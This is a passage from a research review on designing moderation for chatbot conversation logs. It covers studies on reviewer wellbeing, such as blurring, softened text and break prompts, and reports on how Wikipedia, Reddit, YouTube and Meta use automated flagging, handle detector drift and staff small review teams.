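*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tried greyscale and blurred images with Google's own reviewers on live queues. Reviewers saw ordinary images for two weeks, then greyscale (76 people) or blurred (37 people) images for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which irritated people even though they could see the original image by hovering over it. Neither change affected negative feelings. With greyscale, reviewers still caught the most violent images. But everyone saw the ordinary images first and knew what had changed, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

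*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared the six designs that Dang and colleagues had proposed. Crowd workers tested them, apparently with 30 to 38 people in most groups. Each person sorted nine images: three sexual, three violent and three safe. Three of the designs let people lift a strong blur, one by moving a slider, one by clicking to uncover a small area permanently, and one by hovering over an area to see it briefly.

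| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover | +0.4 | 18% |

Strong fixed blur and hovering to unblur were about equally good at limiting exhaustion, but people made far more mistakes with fixed blur. Clicking to unblur was the most exhausting, perhaps because it took so many clicks. None of the designs significantly changed how long people took. Das and colleagues recommend hovering, although people found the slider more useful.

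The benefit to mood is less certain. Overall exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering than with no blur, but comfort and the balance of good and bad feelings did not differ significantly. People also answered the exhaustion questions by imagining the task as a job after they had seen only nine images, so their answers are weak evidence of how a year of the work would feel.

The conflict between protecting reviewers and getting accurate answers is clearest for video. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 280 crowd workers in seven groups of 40 watched ten short clips of car crashes and answered 30 questions about the weather, the place and the number of cars. The middle column shows how many of ten negative emotions rose significantly during the task.

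| Condition | Negative emotions that rose | Correct answers out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary video | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Text about the value of the work | 9 | 22.5 |
| Video about the value of the work | 6 | 22.9 |
| Pleasant videos between the crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon effect | 0 | 13.2 |

The cartoon effect, which redrew each frame with a machine-learning model, prevented any significant rise in negative emotions. It also reduced the number of correct answers by two-fifths, so it is unsuitable for important decisions. Greyscale did no better than ordinary video here, so the reviewers' good mood at Google may well have come from expecting it to help. Lee and colleagues compared each group's feelings before and after the task but did not directly compare the groups, so small differences in the middle column mean little. The clips also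 showed no injuries.

A strong blur that lifts where the reviewer hovers the cursor is a reasonable default for images in chat logs, though Google's reviewers disliked something similar. Greyscale is easy to add as an option for reviewers who like it.

### HateBuffer and softened text

These effects don't carry over to text. A reviewer may still be able to tell that someone is lying on the ground in a blurred photograph, but can't read a blurred sentence. A sentence does harm mostly through its meaning, so a reviewer who understands it well enough to judge it has already taken in much of what is disturbing. For example, a Sama worker couldn't stop seeing a scene of child abuse after reading about it.

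*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of softened text so far. The researchers built a tool that covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In a comment saying that women had once again caused Korea's downfall, the tool hid "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". GPT-4o wrote ten milder versions of each comment, and the researchers kept the three that best preserved the meaning.

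Eighty people, with an average age of 24, acted as moderators for a fictional Korean news site. Only 11 had moderated before. Each decided whether to delete or keep the same 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the original text with the targets and offensive phrases marked. A second group saw the text with the targets hidden, a third saw it with the wording softened, and a fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the originals.

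| Average result | Original text | Hidden targets | Softened wording | Both, originals on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Mood before and after (−24 to +24) | 12.0 to 2.0 | 10.7 to 2.7 | 10.4 to 0.2 | 10.4 to −0.3 |
| Fatigue before and after (higher is worse) | 2.6 to 9.1 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 2.8 to 8.4 | 3.8 to 10.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
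| Recall | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

All three altered versions made the comments seem significantly less severe. Three-quarters of those asked agreed that softened wording had protected their wellbeing, and 45% said the same of hidden targets. In interviews, people said they had time to prepare before revealing the original, and some felt less likely to absorb the opinions they were reading. Yet mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

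Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Recall rose slightly in the two groups with softened wording, but the differences could be due to chance. Half the comments were harmless, so the share of harmless comments that people deleted can be calculated from accuracy and recall. It was about 4% in the group that saw the original text and 13% in the group that could reveal the originals. TheRevealing group caught more hate speech mainly because it deleted more comments of both kinds. One participant who saw softened wording said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment because of it. In chat review, the same habit would produce more unnecessary escalations.

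### Why people felt protected but no better

Park and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between what people said and how they felt. One is that softening made each comment milder, but people took 44% more time with the softened wording and so thought about hateful comments for longer. Another is that working out the original wording of a hidden or softened phrase is tiring in itself. The third is that the session was too short for protection to show, since people with the original text read only 50 hateful comments in about 18 minutes.

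The results slightly support the first explanation. People who saw text with the targets hidden took no longer than those who saw the original text, and they had the smallest drop in mood and the smallest rise in fatigue. They had to guess too, which counts a little against the second explanation. But chance could easily produce these differences.

A fourth possibility is that the tool helped somewhat, but the experiment was too small to detect it. With 20 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a large difference. Participants may also have simply liked a tool designed to look after them. Their rating softened comments as milder is not evidence that the tool protected them, and reviewers' enjoyment of a demonstration is not a good reason for an operator to buy a softening tool.

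### A gradual reveal for chat logs

Much of a disturbing conversation may be irrelevant to the reviewer's decision, so an interface for chat logs can reduce exposure in a way that one for single comments can't. Suppose a user and a chatbot have written a 300-message story that includes a torture scene. In message 212, the user steps out of the story and says that the victim is his flatmate. The reviewer needs to read that message closely but can probably skip most of the torture scene.

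The case view described earlier opens at the flagged message. For graphic cases, the operator could put two steps before it:

1. **Content warning.** The screen names the type of material ("graphic violence, possibly fiction") and the length of the log. A reviewer who can't face it today can pass the case on without having read any of it.
2. **Neutral summary.** Two or three plain sentences describe what happens and link to the messages behind them. The summary points to message 212 and leaves out the wounds.
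3. **Relevant passage.** The reviewer reads message 212 and two exchanges on either side in the original words. Gory passages in the chatbot's replies stay covered until the reviewer hovers over them.
4. **Full text.** One click opens everything, with no need to ask permission.

The summary must not suggest a verdict. It also can't replace reading the conversation, because it can leave out the one message that matters. The detector should mark the passages it scored highly even if the summary leaves them out.

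The warning and summary take about 30 seconds to read for each flag. For the 60 urgent flags a day assumed earlier, that adds half an hour, which is more than the 24 minutes left after second readings. If only 20 of the 60 are graphic, showing the warning and summary just for those adds ten minutes. Routine flags don't need them, and reviewers would soon click past a warning that appeared before every jailbreak.

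Nobody has tested this sequence on chat logs. The best support for it comes from HateBuffer's interviews, in which several people valued the chance to prepare themselves, and from the hovering design for images. Its most reliable benefit is that a reviewer who reads five exchanges of a violent story instead of 150 sees far less violence.

### When softening hides intent

Reviewers need to see the relevant passage in the user's own words because the details that disturb them can also show what the user intends. These examples are invented, apart from the Ash user's code.

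| User's words | Softened version | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I've counted the tablets and it's tonight" | User is having suicidal thoughts | Hides the preparation, the method and the time |
| "She'll be sorry when she locks up on Friday" | User is angry with a woman | Hides a possible place and day |
| "One more essay and I'm jumping off a bridge lol" | User is distressed by schoolwork and mentions suicide | Hides the joke and may cause a false alarm |
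| A red shape, in the Ash user's code | A red shape | Changes nothing, because the danger was never in the wording |

HateBuffer's participants also missed slurs when the tool hid a comment's target or softened its wording. When they looked back over their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept, many of which contained slurs that the tool had covered or replaced with neutral words. Participants who could reveal the original text were able to catch these slurs.

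An operator can reduce the risk by softening descriptions but never statements about what someone plans to do. The tool could hide a description of a wound, but it should leave unchanged any mention of the target, means, place or time, and anything that shows how serious the user is. Because a model will sometimes get this distinction wrong, reviewers should have to open the original passage before they dismiss or escalate a case of possible danger.

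Under that rule, softening can still spare reviewers much of the log in a dangerous case, but not the worst sentence. It is even more useful for people who don't have to judge intent. Someone grouping last month's cases by topic or a manager checking how long cases waited can work from neutral summaries. An engineer fixing a fault in the chatbot may need the chatbot's exact words but rarely needs the user's description of an assault.

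Some reviewers may avoid the original text even when they need it. One HateBuffer participant found it less stressful not to look and revealed the original wording only twice. A supervisor of chat reviewers could see this avoidance in the access log and should treat it first as a possible sign of strain, since a reviewer who can't bear to open the text may need different work.

The record of each decision should also state which version of the conversation the reviewer read. Park and colleagues point out that users who appeal will argue about the words they wrote, while the moderator may have judged a paraphrase. Whoever hears the appeal should read the original.

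### Why the tools must be optional and fast

Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, argue that softening tools must be optional and well built, because reviewers are unlikely to use tools that are slow, clumsy or make their work less accurate, and such tools can add to their frustration. They draw on other people's research and don't test this argument themselves, but the experiments mostly support it. Blur irritated Google's reviewers, and repeated clicking tired Das and colleagues' crowd workers.

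Speed also matters for users in danger. If softened wording slowed chat reviewers by 44%, as it did HateBuffer's participants, the example team could read about 156 cases a day instead of 225. It would leave 51 of its 207 daily flags unread, and the users in those conversations unprotected. Preparing the softened text in advance would avoid a loading delay, but reviewers would still spend time wondering what the original said.

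Reviewers also differ in what they want. In the group that could reveal the original text, half of those interviewed did so often, because they felt responsible for getting the decision right. For them, covering the text mostly added clicks. Each reviewer should be able to choose settings by category, since someone may want descriptions of child abuse covered but not threats. A single key should turn the covers off for the current case. The operator shouldn't use these settings in performance appraisals, or reviewers will choose whatever makes them look tough.

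Reviewers can turn off the blur or the warning without affecting anyone else, but they shouldn't be able to opt out of reading the original passage in a dangerous case.

### Break prompts

Even a well-designed interface leaves some disturbing text to read, and people absorbed in difficult work may not notice that it is affecting them. Mihalache and Szostak therefore recommend automatic break reminders, triggered by how long someone has been exposed or how severe the content was. For chat review, severity is the better trigger, because an hour of false alarms about homework is rarely upsetting. The system could count the cases that a reviewer marks as possible danger and suggest a break after every third one.

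The reminder should appear only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. If another emergency is waiting, a colleague should take it.

The right break length depends on the work. Mihalache and Szostak cite research suggesting that complex or emotionally taxing tasks may need breaks of 20 minutes or more, while repetitive screen work benefits from short, frequent ones. Park and colleagues mention a standard recommendation of 7.5 minutes after every 50 minutes of reviewing. A chat reviewer does both kinds of work. At the rate Park and colleagues mention, five hours of reading a day would require about 45 minutes of short breaks. Someone who reads 12 serious cases would also get four longer breaks, which take 80 minutes if each lasts 20. Together the breaks take just over two hours, leaving less than an hour of an eight-hour day for lunch and meetings. To save time, the operator could let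 a long break replace the next short one.

Reviewers should be able to change how often the reminders appear, how long the breaks last and what they do during them. They could take a short walk, do a breathing exercise or play a shape-fitting game, which may make intrusive images less likely to form. The evidence for these activities comes from other settings, and making any of them compulsory would be unwise.

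In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, judge fake social media posts containing racism, sexism and threats. Participants could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes.

The pictures did not reduce stress, fatigue or distress. Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures reported about half a standard deviation more fatigue than those who saw only the words. They also reported more distress, by 0.64 standard deviations for pictures of animals and 0.77 for landscapes. Less experienced moderators showed no significant difference.

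Cook and colleagues suggest that doing nothing may be more restful, that a picture of a kitten might remind experienced moderators of the innocent people they are trying to protect, or that a pleasant picture makes the next hateful post feel worse by contrast. They measured none of these directly. The experiment was also seriously flawed because a survey error let people choose one of three links instead of being assigned to a group at random, and nobody measured their fatigue or distress beforehand. The groups may therefore have differed from the start, and the finding that pictures do harm is much weaker than the finding that they didn't help.

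The pleasant videos in Lee and colleagues' experiment seemed to work better, since only irritability rose significantly. This may be because videos hold people's attention more than still images, or because car crashes without injuries are easier to forget than racist abuse. Neither study involved private conversations with people in danger, where a cheerful clip straight after a suicide note could easily feel grotesque. A blank screen is the safer default, with cheerful clips as an option for reviewers who want them.

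## Review practices that have lasted

HateBuffer's participants reviewed comments for less than half an hour, and many other experiments on review interfaces are about as short. Such experiments can't show whether a practice still works after its designers have left, the number of flags has doubled and a new model has replaced the old detector. Wikipedia, YouTube, Reddit and Meta have all been through changes like these, and some figures are available from each. These figures mostly concern public posts, which other people can see and correct, so they apply only partly to private chats.

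### Machine flags on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so volunteers check recent edits and undo the bad ones. Bots undo the most obvious vandalism, other software marks doubtful edits, and people decide what to do about those. This division of work has lasted more than a decade, though the underlying models have changed several times.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied how doubtful edits were flagged on 23 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2019 to March 2020. A tool called RCFilters put coloured flags beside edits, based on scores from ORES, a machine-learning model. Volunteers could also see whether the editor had an account and a user page, a profile that most committed editors create early on. They compared edits scoring just above a flag's threshold with those just below it. These edits should be almost equally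 good, so a sudden jump in the share that people undo is probably due to the flag.

A "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance that someone would undo an edit within 48 hours from under 6% to about 17%, and a "likely damaging" flag raised it from about 25% to 47%. But the effect depended on who had made the edit, as these modelled averages show.

| Flag | Editor | Undone just below the threshold | Undone just above it |
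| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits weren't flagged, volunteers were far more likely to undo those by people without accounts than similar-scoring edits by people with accounts. The "likely damaging" flag narrowed that gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. For newcomers with an account but no user page, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap from under 2 points to almost 11. ORES was biased against both groups, which may explain part of these results, and the groups may differ in ways the study couldn't measure.

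The extra reversals don't seem to have been careless. When a third person restores an edit that someone has undone, the reversal was probably a mistake. For editors without accounts, the share of reversals that were undone in this way fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely damaging" threshold. For editors without user pages, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no detectable change.

Chat reviewers see similar information about users, such as earlier flags or account age. An operator can check for unfair treatment by comparing how often reviewers confirm flags for new and established users whose conversations have similar detector scores. If the rates differ, the operator has reason to reread some of those cases with the account details hidden.

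*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examined periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, was down. Bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, but people eventually caught the ones the bot would have removed. According to Gizmodo, five volunteers ran the bot, and its developers said it caught 55% of vandalism. A team that small was enough because thousands of other people were reading the same pages.

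Nobody else reads a private chat, so a detector failure could go unnoticed until someone is hurt. A simple precaution is to send an artificial test conversation through the detector every hour and alert the duty lead if no flag comes back.

### Detectors that drift

A detector can also drift, meaning that it keeps running but becomes less accurate, because users adopt new slang or the operator replaces the chatbot. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* describes a case on Wikipedia, where volunteers' anti-vandalism bots relied largely on ORES, a model that supported few languages and that nobody had retrained "in a long time".

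The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, built a replacement called Automoderator on newer models. To choose thresholds for German Wikipedia, it used about 3.4 million edits from August 2024 to September 2025 to find the score at which the model would wrongly mark 15% of the edits that people had left in place, which was 0.56. The foundation needs far fewer mistakes when edits are reversed automatically. It estimates a false positive rate of about 1% at the threshold discussed on another task page, based on the share of the bot's reversals that someone other than the original editor later undoes.

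Recalculating thresholds from recent decisions is sensible, but Wikipedia's flags influence which edits people reverse, much as suggested verdicts influence reviewers. Treating those reversals as correct answers therefore makes the model seem better at separating good edits from bad ones than it is. A chat operator should recalculate thresholds partly from randomly sampled conversations that reviewers judged without seeing a flag.

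Drift is easy to miss because the number of flags may hardly change. If new slang halved the example detector's recall, the queue would shrink only from 207 flags a day to about 204. The operator could then mistake the fall in confirmed problems for a real improvement, as the school did when its pupils switched to slang.

Running the detector on the same old conversations every month can show that it has changed. For example, an operator might keep 200 conversations with confirmed problems, all of which the detector flagged at the time. If it now flags only 180, the detector or its threshold has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model. This test can't show whether the detector misses problems phrased in new slang, because the old conversations don't contain any. To check that, the operator needs recent problems found through user reports or random sampling rather than by the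 detector.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a useful check for false alarms by Wiki Education, a small organisation that supports students who write for Wikipedia. Staff ran a detector of AI-written text on 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022. It flagged 178, none of them from before the launch of ChatGPT. AI-written articles should have been very rare before then, so any flags on those earlier articles would probably have been false alarms. When a new risk has a known starting date, such as the release of a feature, operators can similarly test a detector on conversations from before that date.

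Reviewing the 178 flagged articles still took about half of Wiki Education's staff a month in summer 2025. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, the organisation says it has "no good way" of assessing how much AI-written text the detector misses, a problem that tools for disguising such text will probably make worse.

### Rules nobody owns

Reddit's volunteer moderators have long relied on Automoderator, or Automod, a program that reports or removes posts matching rules the moderators write, usually for particular words or patterns. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 moderators about the tool. According to Lai and colleagues' summary, Automod made moderation more efficient but could also create unnecessary work, and moderators needed better ways to audit how their rules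 performed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) adds that moderators often have to review what Automod has removed and answer complaints about it.

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2025), a study of 156 communities, has the best figures on the effect of automation at Reddit. After communities adopted moderation bots, volunteer moderators did 20.9% more policing, particularly of rules that call for judgement, and were more likely to stay on. In larger communities they also gave users more explanations and suggestions. The bots may have freed moderators for harder decisions, but communities chose when to adopt them, so something else may have caused these changes. The increase in policing also doesn't show that its quality improved.

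Rules can stay in use after the people who understand them have left. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, notes that someone who has since left a community may have written its Automod rules years ago. A new moderator then has to choose between keeping a rule that may no longer make sense and deleting one that may be blocking a lot of spam.

Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer exist.

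A chat operator can avoid much of this with a list that gives every rule an owner, a reason, a date, and two example conversations, one the rule should flag and one it shouldn't. A team that checks each of its 40 rules twice a year has about seven to check each month. Reviewers have already decided on most of the flags, so 15 minutes per rule should be enough to look at the counts and read a few doubtful cases. When an owner leaves, someone else must take over the rule. Until then, the rule should only flag conversations, not close cases or restrict accounts by itself.

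Before changing a rule, the team should test the new version on old conversations. *ModSandbox* (2022) describes a tool that runs a moderator's proposed rule on existing posts and points out likely false alarms and misses. Without such a test, moderators tend to learn about a rule's mistakes only once it is in use.

Reddit's Rules Hub, a possible successor to keyword rules, uses large language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators decide whether it flags or removes posts. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and plans a wider release later in 2026, Horne reports. But one moderator complained that it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules and called Automod "load bearing", according to Scott, in *Reddit mods*. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though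 that remains the goal. One moderator's count isn't strong evidence about the tool, but an operator should keep its old rules running until it has checked that the new detector catches what the old rules catch.

### Speed, lost reviewers and successful appeals

The shortage of reviewers that disrupted YouTube's sampling in spring 2020 also affected which videos it removed. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let its detectors remove more videos without human review, which would take down more harmless ones. It chose the second and accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

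The table combines YouTube's figures with those in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter number of reinstated videos and the last row are calculated from the other figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
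| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

At least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were therefore wrong. The real share was probably a good deal higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. It was probably still well below 50%, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. YouTube had stopped giving most creators a strike, a penalty against their channel, for videos removed without human review. That was fair to creators but gave them less reason to appeal, so the appeals may understate the rise in mistakes.

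YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, defended the detectors' speed by pointing out that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). But a harmless video removed within seconds has no views either, so these figures don't show that the removals were right. By September, YouTube was planning to give people a larger share of the review work again. It assigned returning reviewers first to the areas where it thought they would matter most.

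YouTube had no comparable period with both fast removal and a full staff, so the figures can't separate the effect of losing reviewers from the effect of deciding to remove more videos. They support keeping consequences lighter when no person has checked the decision. If two of the example team's three reviewers are ill, the remaining one can read 75 cases a day. The chatbot can still give crisis hotline numbers automatically, but bans and referrals to the police should wait for the reviewer, who should read the most dangerous cases first.

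YouTube made a deliberate choice in an emergency, but everyday speed targets could do similar damage less noticeably. Suppose a manager cuts the time for each case from four minutes to three. The example team can now read 300 flags a day, 93 more than the high threshold produces, so the operator lowers the threshold to fill the time. About 0.25% of the extra flags are real problems, so the 93 added each day include about one real problem every four days. That gain disappears if hurrying raises the share of real problems that reviewers miss from 15% to 18%.

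Nobody seems to have measured how much hurrying raises the miss rate in chat review, but an increase of three percentage points seems possible and would be hard for a manager to notice. A target for how long urgent cases wait is easier to defend than a target for cases per hour, because users in danger benefit from a shorter wait. The operator should track the miss rate on seeded cases alongside wait times.

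### Fewer mistakes and more violent content at Meta

In January 2025 Meta took the opposite approach to YouTube's in 2020. It announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and it focused enforcement on illegal activity and severe violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported the first results. Mistakes halved and Facebook took down less content, but violent content, bullying and harassment increased.

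The next reports show how hard it is to follow such a change. The percentages for violent content are shares of views on Facebook.

| Period | Meta's figures on mistakes | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the changes | – | Just over 0.06% | – |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% since the changes began | Increased | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
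| Q3 2025 | More than 90% of removals correct | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | A bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | About 91% of removals correct | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Violent content's share of views roughly tripled over about 18 months, but the new approach may not have caused all of the increase. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed that quarter's increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase. This admission is good evidence because Meta had strong reasons to prefer another explanation. The later figures are much harder to interpret because Meta changed how it measures violations.

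The drop in mistakes is also weak evidence of better accuracy, because a company that removes 75% fewer posts with the same accuracy will make 75% fewer mistakes. The share of removals that are correct is more informative, but Meta first published it worldwide for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no comparable figure from before the changes. Meta reported that this share rose on Instagram from just over 87% in that quarter to about 92% by mid-2026.

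The example service makes the same trade when it moves from the low threshold to the high one, which cuts false alarms by 80% but triples missed problems. A manager who reports only the drop in false alarms can present this as a success. Each report should give the number of false alarms, an estimate of missed problems with its uncertainty, and any change in how reviewers label cases.

Meta is now handing more decisions to newer AI models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and uses the model only once it consistently does better than the existing system. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to law enforcement. In an early test on sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did, with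 over 60% fewer mistakes. The result is encouraging for automatic detection, though Meta selected which results to publish and gave no sample sizes. It is weak evidence of how well AI can judge whether a user in a long private conversation is in danger.

### What a team of two to five can keep up

A small team has to choose among these practices, and the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence is strongest for Wikipedia's flags, because comparing edits near the thresholds can separate the effect of a flag from the quality of an edit. The ClueBot outages also allow a direct comparison of periods with and without a detector. YouTube's appeals and Meta's reports show outcomes before and after a change, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect. Rule owners, monthly test sets and trials on old conversations are common or sensible precautions without good outcome data.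 They are worth doing because they take little time, perhaps three hours a month for one person.

In a team of three, everyone reads every kind of case, so specialist knowledge has to come from outside. The operator should arrange in advance for a clinician and a threat-assessment expert to take reviewers' calls. Inside the team, one person can look after the detector and its thresholds while another looks after the rules and written criteria, with a deputy for each. In a team of two, the reviewers have to act as each other's deputies.

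Nights are the hardest hours to cover. YouTube says its reviewers check flagged videos 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Someone who works 225 eight-hour days a year covers 1,800 of the 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes almost five people. A team of five could just manage this, but each reviewer would work alone, without a second reader. Two people can cover at most 41% of the year.

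Putting someone on call doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the example service's 60 urgent flags a day arrive evenly and the team works eight hours, 40 arrive outside working hours, or one every 24 minutes. The operator could set a much higher threshold for phone alerts and cut these to two or three a night, but most of the real problems that arrived overnight would then probably wait until morning. After a weekend without cover, 160 urgent flags would be waiting on Monday, and reading them would take almost 11 hours.

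Small services may have nobody reading messages at night, so they should tell users this plainly and make sure the chatbot gives crisis contacts without waiting for a reviewer. A school or clinic may also be able to pass urgent alerts at night to an existing out-of-hours service, if that service has agreed to take them and can see enough of the conversation to act.

Losing a reviewer also hurts a small team more than a large one. When one of two reviewers leaves, the team loses half its reading capacity and that person's memory of why it decided difficult cases as it did. Recorded reasons preserve some of that knowledge. A new reviewer could begin by judging 50 old cases without seeing the decisions, then compare answers with a colleague. The reading takes about three hours and 20 minutes and is best done before the experienced reviewer leaves.
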